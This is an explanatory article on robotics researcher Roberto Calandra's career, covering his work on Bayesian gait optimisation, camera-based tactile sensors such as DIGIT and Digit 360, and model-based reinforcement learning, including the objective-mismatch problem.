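# Roberto Calandra: his career and research in robot learning, touch sensing and AI alignment

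## Who is Roberto Calandra, and how did he get from Darmstadt to Dresden?

Roberto Calandra is an Italian computer scientist who works on machine learning for robots. Since March 2023 he has been a full professor at TU Dresden, a technical university in eastern Germany, where he leads the Learning, Adaptive Systems and Robotics (LASR) lab. In his field, he is best known for his work on touch, especially DIGIT, a small, cheap touch sensor for robot fingers. He has also worked on tuning robot controllers with few trials and on robots that learn to predict the results of their own actions. With a former collaborator on the prediction research, he has written about how companies train language models on human preferences.

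### From Palermo to Menlo Park

Calandra took his bachelor's degree in computer science engineering at the University of Palermo in 2009, with a thesis on designing and building a mobile robot. He took a master's degree in machine learning and data mining at Aalto University in Finland in 2011, according to the career record in TU Dresden's *Prof. Roberto Calandra*. His master's thesis was on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. From May to December 2010 he also worked at Aalto as a research assistant to the statistician Aki Vehtari. There he analysed data with Gaussian processes, the statistical models central to his later doctorate, and helped develop a software toolbox for them, according to his curriculum vitae (Calandra, 2016).

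In January 2012 Calandra moved to TU Darmstadt as a doctoral student under Jan Peters, with Marc Deisenroth as second supervisor. His student web page jokingly listed his main interest as "Artificial Stupidity", because he cared less about intelligence than about machines that adapt and keep learning. He interned at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, from July to October 2015 and defended his thesis in August 2016.

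He then worked with Sergey Levine as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2016 to 2018, according to his homepage. In 2018 he became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, later renamed Meta AI, where he founded the robotics lab in Menlo Park, California, and stayed until 2023. According to a biography from ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, during those years he was also programme chair of the 2020 AISTATS conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, and guest editor of a journal issue on Bayesian optimisation, the central method in his thesis.

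### The chair in Dresden

TU Dresden hired Calandra for a new post, the Chair of Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The university's announcement, *The Faculty of Computer Science welcomes Prof. Roberto Calandra* (2023), describes the chair's task as analysing what machine-learning models have learned and making their decisions explainable. The title fitted him loosely, as his own plans in the same announcement were for machine learning, reinforcement learning, robotics and touch sensing. It was still in use in May 2024. By October 2025, when TU Dresden's *Roberto Calandra holds keynote at IROS 2025* (2025) reported on his talk at a large robotics conference in Hangzhou, he was Professor of Machine Learning for Robotics, a title that describes his work much better. TU Dresden's *Chair of Machine Learning for Robotics (CeTi)* still lists him as chair holder in 2026.

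The chair and the LASR Lab are the same group under two names. The lab belongs to the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in the Faculty of Computer Science, and its topics include decision-making under uncertainty, robot manipulation (handling objects) and touch. The "CeTi" in the chair's official name stands for the Centre for Tactile Internet with Human-in-the-Loop, a large research cluster at TU Dresden. The cluster, which created the chair, studies how people and machines can exchange skills and work together, in the same room or at a distance. Calandra told CeTI that he joined because he had spent the previous five years working on giving robots a sense of touch, which closely matched the cluster's aims. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, is funding a second phase of the cluster from January 2026 to December 2032, according to TU Dresden's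 *Cluster of Excellence CeTI*.

He also has two smaller roles. He has been a scientific adviser to the company Kyber Labs since May 2023, and he is a research fellow at the Barkhausen Institut, where the fellows are professors who advise the institute on strategy and work with its groups.

Calandra's main honour so far is the Early Academic Career Award from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, an international professional body. *2024 IEEE RAS Award Recipients Announced* (2024) lists him as one of five winners, "for contributions to touch sensing, processing, and their application to manipulation". He received the award in Yokohama on 16 May 2024, according to TU Dresden's *TUD researcher Prof. Roberto Calandra honored* (2024).

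### The people he works with

Peters is Calandra's longest-standing collaborator. According to KI-Campus, a German learning platform, he is a professor at TU Darmstadt and also does research at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. TU Darmstadt's *Roberto Calandra's Publications* lists papers the two wrote together from 2012 to 2025, long after Calandra had left Darmstadt. The same list includes papers with Deisenroth from 2012 to 2016, the years of Calandra's doctorate. Deisenroth was at Imperial College London for much of that time and later became a professor at University College London. Levine, who hosted Calandra at Berkeley from 2016 to 2018, specializes in robot learning there and co-founded the company Physical Intelligence.

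Calandra's work in California brought three more collaborators. Nathan Lambert was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he began publishing with Calandra in 2019. Their joint papers up to 2023 range from learned models of flying robots to the training of language models, and Lambert later worked on language models at the Allen Institute for AI. Brandon Amos, a researcher at Facebook AI Research, joined them in 2020 and 2021 for work on learned dynamics models. Mike Lambeta, an engineer at the same company, led the design of the DIGIT sensor. His papers with Calandra include one that introduced the sensor in 2020 and one that presented a dataset combining touch, vision and language in 2024. *RCT* (2026), a newer collection of robot touch data, cites both papers.

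### Some vocabulary

Much of this work uses the terms of reinforcement learning, which a walking robot can illustrate. The robot's *state* at any moment is the angles of its joints, their speeds, and which foot is on the ground. An *action* is something it does, such as sending a current to each motor. A **policy** is the rule it uses to choose its next action. A **reward** is a numerical score for how well the task is going, for instance how far the robot has moved forward in the last tenth of a second, with a large deduction for a fall.

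**Reinforcement learning** (RL) means learning a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The robot acts, the computer adds up the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy in the direction that seems to increase the reward. Trials on a real robot take time and wear out parts, so researchers look for ways to need fewer of them. One way is to learn a **dynamics model**, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. With a good model, a computer can simulate many actions before the robot moves. *Model-based* RL uses a learned dynamics model to choose actions or to train the policy.

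Another approach, which Calandra became known for as a student, uses no dynamics model. It treats each whole walk as one experiment with a single score, and focuses on choosing the next experiment well.

### The doctoral thesis

Calandra defended his thesis on 3 August 2016, with Peters and Michael Osborne as examiners, and TU Darmstadt published it as *Bayesian Modeling for Optimization and Control in Robotics* (2017). In it, he argues that robot hardware has improved enormously, but experts still design and tune control software by hand for each robot and task, which keeps robots out of most places where they might be useful. He proposes letting robots learn from data, using models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

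The model in question is the **Gaussian process**, a statistical model that gives each prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty. Its basic assumption is that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a function called the *kernel*, k(a, b), puts a number on how similar two inputs are. Suppose a robot has tried several settings and recorded the results in a list y. Let K be the table of similarities between every pair of settings tried so far, with an allowance for measurement noise on its diagonal, and let **k** be the list of similarities between those settings and a new one, x. The prediction for x and its variance (the square of the uncertainty) are then

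μ(x) = **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**

The first line combines past results, usually giving the most weight to those from settings similar to x. The second starts with the model's uncertainty before any data and subtracts the reduction due to earlier trials, which leaves little uncertainty near settings already tried and nearly all of it far from them.

#### Learning the features along with the model

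All of this depends on how the kernel measures similarity, and the usual kernels assume that the output changes about as smoothly in one region as in another. That assumption often fails for robots. A foot a millimetre above the floor is in almost the same position as a foot touching it, but the forces on the leg are very different.

A common fix is to transform the inputs into more suitable *features* first and then fit the Gaussian process to those. Standard methods, such as principal component analysis, choose the features by looking at the inputs alone. They keep the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not those directions have any bearing on the thing to predict. In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2014), Calandra, Peters, Deisenroth and the statistician Carl Rasmussen instead learned both parts at once. Their predictor is F(x) = G(M(x)), where M turns the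 raw input into features, as a neural network can, and G is a Gaussian process on top. Training adjusts the parameters of M and G together to make one quantity as small as possible, the negative log marginal likelihood:

½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y + ½ log |K| + (n/2) log 2π

Here n is the number of data points, and K now measures similarity between features, so it changes whenever M does. The first term is large when the model fits the data badly, and the second is large when the model is so flexible that it could fit almost any data. Because M is trained with the same formula as G, it learns features that help the prediction.

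*Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) builds on the method and describes it as better than standard kernels at handling sudden steps and patterns at several scales. The gain is largest where the raw inputs violate the usual smoothness assumption. Elsewhere the method may not be worth using, because M adds parameters, and a flexible M can fit noise when there are few data points.

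#### Feeling contact on the iCub

The first robot in the thesis is the iCub, a child-sized humanoid with touch sensors spread over its body like a skin. The task was to learn a model of its *inverse dynamics*, which predicts the torques, or turning forces, that the motors must supply to produce a desired motion.

For an arm moving through free air, engineers can write that relation down from the masses and lengths of its parts. When the arm leans on a table, the table pushes back, and the torques have to change by an amount that depends on where the contact is and how hard it presses. The analytical approach calculates this change from geometry, which requires carefully measuring where every sensing point sits on the body. Calandra, working with Serena Ivaldi and others, had the robot learn from examples how patterns of skin readings correspond to changes in torque. The learned model could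 recognise and compensate for contacts it had no description of, without anyone having to map the skin first.

On the real iCub, the learned model predicted better than the best analytical models of the time, and using it for control made the robot follow its intended movements significantly more accurately. In this work, Calandra also first explored an idea he would spend years on, that a robot can use touch directly as data without an engineer having to model the physics first.

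#### Choosing the next trial

The second robot, a two-legged walker called Fox, was cheap and fragile, and nobody had a usable model of how it moved. It did have a working controller, with adjustable parameters that determined its gait. According to TU Darmstadt's project page, there were eight of these parameters, and success was measured by walking speed and reliability.

With five possible values each, the eight parameters give 390,625 different gaits, and testing them all at one a minute would keep the robot walking day and night for about nine months. In practice, an expert tunes the parameters by trial and error for weeks. A different floor or a replacement motor can then spoil a good gait, and the expert has to start over.

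**Bayesian optimisation** searches for good settings in few trials by using a statistical model to choose the next trial. The robot first walks with a few settings, perhaps random ones, and the computer records the score of each. The computer then fits a Gaussian process to those scores, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried setting. A formula called the *acquisition function* combines the two into a single number, and the computer finds the setting where that number is highest, without the robot having to walk. The robot then walks with that setting, the computer adds the new score to the data, and the cycle repeats until the gait is good enough or time runs out.

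Suppose, as an invented example, that the acquisition function is the predicted speed plus twice the uncertainty. The model predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, with an uncertainty of 0.02 because the robot has already tried several similar gaits. It predicts only 0.25 for gait B, but with an uncertainty of 0.10 because the robot has tried nothing like it. A scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.34 and B scores 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.45. The robot tries B next because of its greater uncertainty, even though A's predicted speed is higher.

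If B walks at 0.27 when tested, the model then predicts about 0.27 for it, with an uncertainty of perhaps 0.03, and its score falls to 0.33. If the two gaits are different enough that this result doesn't change the estimate for A, then A has the higher score, 0.34, and is tried next. The search has used one trial to learn that B performs about as predicted. If B had walked at 0.40, the same trial would have revealed a promising region that a search giving less weight to uncertainty would have ignored. Raising the factor of two would make the search favour uncertain gaits more, and setting it to zero would make it repeat whatever already looks best.

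#### What Fox learned

In *Bayesian Gait Optimization for Bipedal Locomotion* (2014), Calandra and colleagues first tested the method on a textbook control problem, where it came close to the best possible solution, and then on Fox. They separately compared it with other automatic methods: searching a regular grid, picking settings at random, and following the estimated slope of the score uphill. *An Experimental Evaluation of Bayesian Optimization on Bipedal Locomotion* (2013) reports that the whole comparison took more than 1,800 trials on a real two-legged robot. That is a large number for robotics, and it makes the evidence stronger than one lucky run would. A single search needs only a small part of that total.

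The fullest account is the journal article *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Gaits under Uncertainty* (2015), by Calandra, Peters, Deisenroth and the locomotion researcher André Seyfarth, in which Fox reaches reliable gaits of up to 0.45 metres per second. Calandra writes in the thesis that tuning that had taken weeks now took a day. In results like this, I think the time saved matters more than the speed, because a lab can repeat a day's work whenever a motor breaks.

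The method improved an existing controller with few adjustable parameters. A neural-network policy may have thousands or millions, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation becomes unreliable well before that, because the search space grows too fast for even a few hundred trials to explore it well. Calandra later turned to learned dynamics models for robots with such policies.

#### When one score is not enough

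The Fox experiments relied on a single number to measure how good a gait was, but one number often can't capture what a designer wants. A designer may want a robot that is both fast and energy-efficient, and past a certain point, improving one worsens the other. A designer who combines the two in a fixed formula has to choose the trade-off before seeing which combinations are possible.

The last part of the thesis therefore looks for all the *Pareto-optimal* settings. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a robot might have three gaits: one that walks at 0.40 metres per second on 30 watts, one at 0.35 on 20 watts, and one at 0.33 on 25 watts. The third is slower than the second and uses more power, so there is no reason to choose it. The other two are both Pareto-optimal, and the designer has to choose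 between more speed and lower power use. The set of all Pareto-optimal settings is called the *Pareto front*.

Noise makes the front hard to find. If a mediocre gait does unusually well in one trial, its measured score can push better gaits off the front, and with few trials there is little to correct the error. Calandra therefore fitted models to the objectives and computed the front from their predictions, which largely average out the luck of single trials. This also gives a continuous curve instead of scattered points, so the designer can pick a compromise that the robot has never tried.

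The same models can show how fragile each compromise is. A gait may work very well at one exact setting, but the robot may fall if a parameter shifts slightly, as happens when joints wear. The framework lets the designer add measures of robustness and weigh them against speed and energy. The designer still has to choose the objectives, and the framework can't account for anything they leave out.

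## How has he worked to give robots a sense of touch?

Calandra first worked with touch during his doctorate, on the iCub robot's sensitive skin. At Berkeley he turned to sensors that record touch as an image, and tested whether they help a robot pick things up. At Meta, and later in Dresden, he helped build such sensors.

### Turning contact into a picture

A robot that picks up a mug usually relies on an external camera. The image shows where the mug is and its rough shape, but not how hard the fingers are pressing or how slippery the surface is. The fingers also hide the points where they touch the mug. So a grip that will slip can look the same on camera as one that will hold.

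A **vision-based tactile sensor** has a camera behind the surface that touches an object. At Berkeley, Calandra used GelSight, a sensor that came from Edward Adelson's work at MIT. Its surface is a pad of clear, rubbery gel with a reflective coating on the outside. Coloured lights shine on the coating from different directions, and a small camera films it from inside. When a key presses into the pad, the coating takes on the key's shape. Each slope reflects the most light from the source it faces, so the key's ridges appear as changes in colour and shading.

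The picture also reflects force, because a harder push makes a deeper dent. If the object starts to slip, its texture moves across the image and the gel stretches. Working all this out from the physics of the gel is difficult. But the sensor produces ordinary images, so researchers can give them to neural networks designed for photographs, which learn which patterns matter.

According to *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a review of the field's history, a group in Aberystwyth built such a sensor about 30 years before the approach became a main theme of research. Interest grew quickly only in the mid-2010s, shortly before Calandra arrived at Berkeley.

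### Does touch help a robot grasp?

For *The Feeling of Success* (2017), Calandra, Owens and colleagues put a GelSight sensor on each finger of a robot arm's two-finger gripper. The arm made 9,269 attempts to pick up objects from a set of 106. Each attempt took about a minute, for a total of more than six days. The robot chose its grip partly at random, closed its fingers, lifted, and waited two seconds. If it was still holding the object, the grasp counted as a success.

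The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the outcome from data recorded before the lift, until the fingers had closed. Some networks received only camera images, some only touch data, and some both. The researchers tested all of them on objects that were not in the training data.

A year later, in *More Than a Feeling*, Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2018) used predictions to choose how the robot should adjust its grip. The 2017 network could evaluate only the robot's current grip, so the robot had to try random grips until one looked good enough. That usually took two or three attempts, but once it took 45. The 2018 network also receives a proposed adjustment, such as moving two centimetres to the left and squeezing harder, and predicts whether the adjusted grip will hold. The computer scores 5,000 possible adjustments in about 0.6 seconds, and the robot makes the one with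 the best score. The researchers trained the network on data from about 6,450 grasps of 65 objects.

| Input to the network | Correct predictions, current grip (2017) | Correct predictions, adjusted grip (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| Touch only | 75.6% | 79.3% |
| Camera and touch | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| Chance | 61.8% | 62.8% |

Touch alone beat the colour camera alone in both studies, and adding the camera to touch improved the result only slightly. But part of the gap in 2017 came from the choice of camera, since a depth camera, which measures distances, reached 73.2%.

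The difference was larger when the robot used the predictions to choose its grips. In the 2017 study, it picked up 12 unfamiliar objects 94% of the time with vision and touch, and 80% of the time with vision alone. Without touch, it sometimes tried to lift an object that one of its fingers had missed. The 2018 system also reached 94%, on 11 unfamiliar objects. It lifted one of these, a tea cup, in 95 of 100 attempts, while the vision-only version lifted it in 38 of 50. The system did poorly on a harder set of objects until the researchers collected more data and retrained it.

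The 2018 network could also let the robot grip more gently. When the researchers asked for the weakest grip with a predicted success rate above 90%, the average force on the tea cup fell from 20 newtons to 10, and the robot still succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts.

These comparisons are fair for a robot that learns from a few thousand grasps. An earlier vision-only system had trained on about 40 times as much data, and Calandra and his colleagues suspected that their vision-only model did badly mainly because their dataset was small, but they didn't test whether more data would close the gap.

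The sensors' gels also wore out and tore, and each replacement produced slightly different images. A new gel made the predictions worse until the training data included several gels. The sensors were too bulky for a hand with several fingers.

### DIGIT

Lambeta, Chou and colleagues (2020), a Facebook team that included Calandra, tackled these practical problems in *DIGIT*. The DIGIT sensor works on the same principle as GelSight but measures 20 by 27 by 18 millimetres and weighs about 20 grams. It has less than a seventh of the volume of the GelSight fingertip the team compared it with, and is small enough to fit on every finger of a robot hand. To save space, the team designed its own circuit boards around a tiny camera that records 60 frames a second.

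To make DIGIT more durable, the team developed a new way of coating its gel. They tested it by dragging an abrasive tip across it and two GelSight-type gels, then measuring the light that came through, which increases as a coating wears away. After 15 passes, the light had risen by 0.3% for DIGIT's gel, compared with 805% and 918% for the other two. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because DIGIT's coating let through about 40 times as much light to begin with. Even so, the other gels were too badly torn to use after five passes. One of them was made for precise 3D measurement, not for robots.

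The sensor's parts press together without tools, and a single screw holds the replaceable gel. The team estimated that, in a batch of 1,000, each sensor would cost about $15 to make, including $8 for electronic components.

#### Rolling a marble

To test DIGIT on a hard task, the team had a robot hand roll a glass marble between its thumb and middle finger. The marble drops if the fingers press too lightly and shoots out if they press too hard. The hand first practised by itself in 4,800 trials of about ten seconds each, moving its fingers at random. The marble then fell into a bowl that returned it to the starting position.

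The computer learned a dynamics model from these trials. It first reduced each touch image to three numbers, two for the marble's position and one for how deeply it was pressed into the gel. The three numbers from each of the two fingers, plus eight joint angles, gave 14 numbers to describe the situation. The computer then used the model to search for the sequence of finger movements that would bring the marble closest to its target.

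Each decision required about 300,000 predictions, which took 1.4 seconds. An older model that predicted whole images was more accurate but would have needed 69 seconds, too long to control a hand.

In 50 test runs, the learned controller brought the marble steadily closer to its target, while a simpler, manually tuned controller moved it further away on average. The robot hand still dropped the marble in about a quarter of the runs. The experiment showed that DIGIT's images are good enough for delicate control. Unlike the grasping studies, it did not compare performance with and without touch.

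#### From open design to product

The team published the full design so that other labs could build the sensor. In November 2021, Meta AI's *Teaching robots to perceive, understand, and interact through touch* announced that GelSight, the MIT spin-off that sells the original sensor, would also manufacture DIGIT. Meta also released two companion software tools. TACTO simulates the images that a touch sensor would produce, so researchers can test ideas without hardware. PyTouch is a library of pretrained models for tasks such as detecting contact or slip.

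Calandra told Popular Science that DIGIT sensors cost about $15 (*One of Facebook’s first moves as Meta*). That matches the manufacturing estimate, but labs pay far more to buy one. According to *GelSlim 4.0* (2024), which presents a competing open design, DIGIT sold for $350 in 2024 and a replacement gel for $40. Putting a sensor on each finger of a four-fingered hand would therefore cost $1,400. DIGIT was still cheaper than the GelSight Mini, which sold for $499.

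Calandra's own biography describes DIGIT as the most widely used sensor of its kind. Other groups do use and modify it. *DigiTac* (2022), for example, combines it with TacTip, a rival design that tracks small pins inside a soft skin. But most work on dexterous hands doesn't use this kind of sensor. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, covers 113 papers that present methods. In only eight does the final policy read a touch sensor mounted on the hand, and almost none of those eight use a high-resolution one. The survey doesn't rank camera-based sensors by popularity, so Calandra's claim may well be true.

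### Digit 360

In the same 2021 interview, Calandra pointed out that DIGIT measured only the shape of a contact and sensed on one side, whereas a human finger is curved, feels in all directions and also registers temperature and vibration. *Digitizing Touch with an Artificial Multimodal Fingertip* (Lambeta, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented a sensor meant to fill these gaps. The team came from Meta, TU Dresden and Berkeley, and Calandra was one of the two leads listed as corresponding authors.

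Digit 360 has a domed gel tip, and a custom fisheye lens lets one camera film its whole inner surface. The team counts about 8.3 million *taxels*, or sensing points. At the very tip, the sensor can distinguish features seven micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. A neural network estimates the force pressing straight into the tip with a typical error of 1.01 millinewtons, about the weight of a tenth of a gram, and sideways force with a typical error of 1.27 millinewtons. Both errors grow by up to 40% towards the side of the finger.

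The camera takes 240 images a second, which is too slow to catch fine vibrations, so microphones inside the fingertip pick up those of up to 10,000 cycles a second. Other sensors measure pressure, movement, heat and some gases. In one test, the robot tapped an opaque bottle, and the vibrations showed how much water was in it, although the camera images looked almost identical. In another, a network identified samples by their smell with 91% accuracy. The team also recorded data from four fingertips while a robot hand handled kitchen objects. Movement data were best for recognising the action, and touch images and sound were best for the material.

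A small processor in the Digit 360 fingertip can run a neural network and command the robot's finger directly, like a reflex. The delay between touch and response was 1.2 milliseconds, compared with more than 6 for DIGIT connected to an external computer. Much of the reduction came from other parts of the new design, since Digit 360 took 2.5 milliseconds with an external computer.

Lambeta and colleagues conclude that the sensor outperforms a human fingertip. The measurements support this for fine detail and small forces, but most of the tests involved recognising things, which is a separate problem from handling them. Later groups have begun to work on handling. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) used four Digit 360 fingertips to study grasping, and cites other recent projects that use the sensor to train models on about a million contacts and to predict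 what will happen when a hand touches something.

### A finger for medical examinations

A camera inside the fingertip limits how small the finger can be. *Using Fiber Optic Bundles to Miniaturize Vision-Based Tactile Sensors* (Di, Dugonjic and colleagues, 2024) describes DIGIT Pinki, a sensor whose camera and lights sit outside the fingertip and connect to the gel through bundles of optical fibres. The sensor is 15 millimetres wide, about the size of a woman's index fingertip. Each fibre core acts as one pixel, so the smaller size reduces resolution, but the sensor can still distinguish details of 0.22 millimetres.

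Calandra and his co-authors, many of them at Stanford, chose the prostate examination as a test. Doctors feel for hard lumps with a gloved finger, and their judgement depends on experience. The researchers made six artificial prostates from soft silicone, embedded harder lumps in them, and pressed the sensor against them by hand. A neural network sorted the recordings into six levels of hardness without error, even when a piece of medical glove covered the sensor. However, the training and test data came from different parts of the same recordings, so the researchers did not test the network on any artificial prostate that was absent from its training data.

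They also tested one real prostate, just after surgeons had removed it. They pressed the sensor about 30 times on a cancerous spot and 30 times on a healthy one, and the network told the two apart perfectly, even though the surgeon had judged the tumour impossible to feel by hand. But with only one spot of each type, the network may have learned a difference unrelated to cancer. The researchers note that this was not a full medical study, and they did not test the sensor on living patients. A press release from TU Dresden (2024) suggested that robots with such fingertips could one day make precise diagnoses, but that would require much more evidence.

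### Lighting a match

The clearest recent test of what touch adds is *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (Funk, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Jan Peters's group in Darmstadt that Calandra co-authored. The team taught a robot arm to strike a match, which requires bringing the match head to the striking surface and then moving it sideways, fast enough and with the right pressure. A journal version followed in 2026.

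A person guided the arm through 20 successful match strikes, which took less than an hour, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The robot had a camera on its wrist and a touch sensor called Evetac in its gripper. Funk, Peters and colleagues had built the sensor and described it in *Evetac* (2023). It uses an event camera, which reports changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking complete pictures at fixed intervals. The match's position and angle in the gripper varied from trial to trial, so the robot could not just replay one movement.

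The best policies using both vision and touch lit the match in 80% of 30 trials, compared with 20% of 30 for the best using vision alone, a difference far too large to be luck. The vision-only robot mostly failed because it misjudged the contact, missing the surface, pressing too lightly, or pressing so hard that the match slid through its fingers. The robot also did badly with touch alone, usually because it struck in the wrong place.

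Touch helped even when it was available only during training. The researchers hid the touch data from the network half the time as it learned, then ran it with vision alone, and its success rate doubled to 40%. With 70 demonstrations, the vision-only robot came close to what the robot with touch had achieved with 20, but it fell behind again when the researchers changed the striking surface. On a second task, wiping a line off a whiteboard, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with touch and 13% without.

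### Where camera-based touch stands now

Robot builders can choose from several other kinds of touch sensor. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025), which reviews commercial sensors, finds no widely accepted solution yet. Magnetic sensors such as uSkin have small magnets in a layer of rubber, above chips that detect the magnets' movement. Calandra's colleagues at Meta developed another magnetic sensor, ReSkin, a peel-off skin two to three millimetres thick. Other sensors measure force directly at a number of points. One of these, PapillArray, takes up to 1,000 readings a second.

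Camera-based sensors give far more spatial detail than these, but they need room for a lens and lights. They are often slower too, though Digit 360's microphones and Evetac's event camera reduce that disadvantage. Wear remains a problem despite DIGIT's tougher gel. In the match study, Funk and colleagues had to put a plastic sleeve over each match because direct contact could easily tear the gel. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a recent attempt at a longer-lasting design.

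Some tasks may not need the extra detail. *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025) found that touch matters for a two-finger gripper when its vision is imperfect, but that fine spatial resolution seems unnecessary. The direction of the overall force was more useful. However, a simple gripper can barely move an object within its grasp. Detail may matter more for the multi-fingered hands that Calandra's team designed DIGIT for.

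Another obstacle is that many robot hands learn in simulation before they touch anything real, and soft contact is hard to simulate well. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites the developers of the ORCA hand, who left touch out of their reinforcement learning for this reason. Another system, HORA, learned to rotate objects in its hand without touch or vision.

In 2021, Meta AI listed "convincing demonstrations of previously unrealizable tasks" as one of the things touch research still needed. Of Calandra's own projects, the match study, which appeared in spring 2025, comes closest to such a demonstration. But another team had already taught a robot to light matches, although that robot always held the match in the same position.

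## Why can an accurate model still control a robot badly?

Calandra also studied robots that learn to predict the results of their own actions. In 2018 he and his colleagues at Berkeley showed that such predictions can greatly reduce the number of trials a robot needs. In 2020 he helped identify a weakness in how researchers usually train the model that makes these predictions. They train it to be accurate on average, but a few errors at critical moments can still ruin the robot's plan.

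### Learning to predict, then planning

Model-based reinforcement learning repeats one cycle. The robot acts, at first randomly, and the computer records every transition: a state, the action the robot took, and the state that followed. The computer fits a dynamics model to all the transitions so far. It then plans by using the model to simulate many sequences of actions, adding up the reward each would bring, and has the robot carry out the best one. These actions produce new data, often from situations the robot had not reached before, and the cycle starts again. The marble experiment with DIGIT followed the same steps, but only once.

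The alternative, *model-free* learning, adjusts the policy directly according to the reward. If a walking robot falls after two seconds, a model-free method learns mainly that the attempt scored badly. A dynamics model can learn from every moment before the fall, since each one shows how the legs respond to the motors. The computer can then test thousands of action sequences on the model without moving the robot. Because the model does not depend on the reward, engineers can reuse it for new tasks on the same robot.

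Before 2018, model-based methods usually learned quickly but ended up controlling robots less well than model-free ones. Gaussian processes, the models from Calandra's thesis, need little data, but they model abrupt changes poorly and become too slow as data accumulate. Neural networks handle both abrupt changes and large datasets better, but they easily overfit a small dataset and then predict badly.

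Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined neural networks with estimates of uncertainty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), trains five networks. Each predicts an average next state and a spread around it, which captures randomness in the robot's movement. Because each network learns from its own random selection of the data, the five tend to agree where the robot has collected plenty of data and disagree where it has little.

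To plan, the computer draws a set of candidate action sequences. For each one, it simulates 20 copies of the robot from the current state. At every step, one of the five networks predicts a range of next states for each copy, and the computer picks a state at random from that range. It averages the total reward over the 20 copies, draws new candidates similar to the best ones, and repeats. A sequence that earns a high reward under one network but ends in a fall under the others gets a mediocre average. The robot then performs only the first action of the best sequence, and the computer plans again from the new state, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

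Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks. In under 100 trials on each, it matched the final performance of PPO, a leading model-free algorithm in 2018. On half-cheetah, in which a flat, two-legged figure learns to run, PPO needed 125 times as much data as PETS, and SAC, another model-free algorithm, needed 8 times as much. A hundred half-cheetah trials amount to about 17 minutes of simulated running.

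The team also compared different kinds of model. The five-network version did best on every task except the simplest, and a single ordinary network did worst. The choice of model mattered more than the method of simulating the future. These results suggested that a more accurate model would give better control.

### Two separate objectives

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, challenged that conclusion. Calandra, by then at Facebook, was one of the four authors. They pointed out that the computer solves two different problems in each cycle:

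Training: choose θ to maximise Σᵢ log p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ; θ)

Control: choose the next actions to maximise E[Σᵢ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]

In the first formula, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and p is the probability that the model gives to the next state s′ after action a in state s. The sum over all recorded transitions is the model's **log-likelihood**, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened. In the second formula, r is the reward, the sum runs over the steps of the plan, and E is the average over the futures that the model predicts.

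The reward appears only in the second formula, so training treats an error at a harmless moment the same as an error at a critical one. Lambert and colleagues called this problem **objective mismatch**, which means optimising one measure in the hope of improving another, even though the second does not reliably improve when the first does.

Suppose two models of a walking robot each make 100 predictions. Model A is off by 0.1 every time, so its average squared error is 0.01. Model B is exactly right 99 times and off by 0.8 once, when the foot lands, so its average squared error is 0.0064. Model B is more accurate by this measure, but a plan that relies on it could tip the robot over.

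Planning can make such errors worse. The computer looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, so a mistake that makes a bad action look good can lead the computer to choose it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues note in *Mismatched No More* that a learning system may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong. Errors also accumulate because the computer feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, whereas training usually checks single steps from recorded states.

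Lambert and colleagues trace the problem to *system identification*, an older practice in which engineers record how a machine behaves across its whole range, fit one model and use it for any task. With nearly unlimited data, the model can be accurate everywhere, so the mismatch hardly matters. But a learning robot collects as little data as possible, mostly from behaviour close to what it is currently trying.

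### What the experiments found

The team used PETS to train 1,000 models on cartpole, in which a moving cart keeps a pole upright, and 2,400 on half-cheetah. They measured each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data, and the average reward over ten trials when the model was used for control. The expert data came from highly successful runs. The on-policy data came from a PETS trial that had solved the task. The third kind was sampled from the whole range of possible states and actions, on a regular grid for cartpole and at random for half-cheetah. If accuracy fully determined performance, the correlation between log-likelihood and reward would be 1 for every kind of data.

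| Data used to measure accuracy | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The low figures in the bottom row are the least surprising, since they measure accuracy in many situations that a competent controller rarely encounters. The more informative on-policy figures suggest that accuracy helps in the situations the robot encounters but doesn't reliably predict which model will control it best. The 0.07 is harder to interpret because an unrecoverable failure in early half-cheetah trials split the models into two groups.

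Some of the mismatch came from how researchers usually measure accuracy. When Lambert and colleagues scored the models on continuous stretches of movement instead of shuffled single steps, the correlations rose, though only slightly for cartpole.

The team also tested cartpole models after each pass through the training data. Reward peaked at a very different point in training from where prediction error was lowest. After 500 passes, the error was still falling slowly, but control had got worse. An engineer who keeps the model with the lowest error may therefore discard one that controls better.

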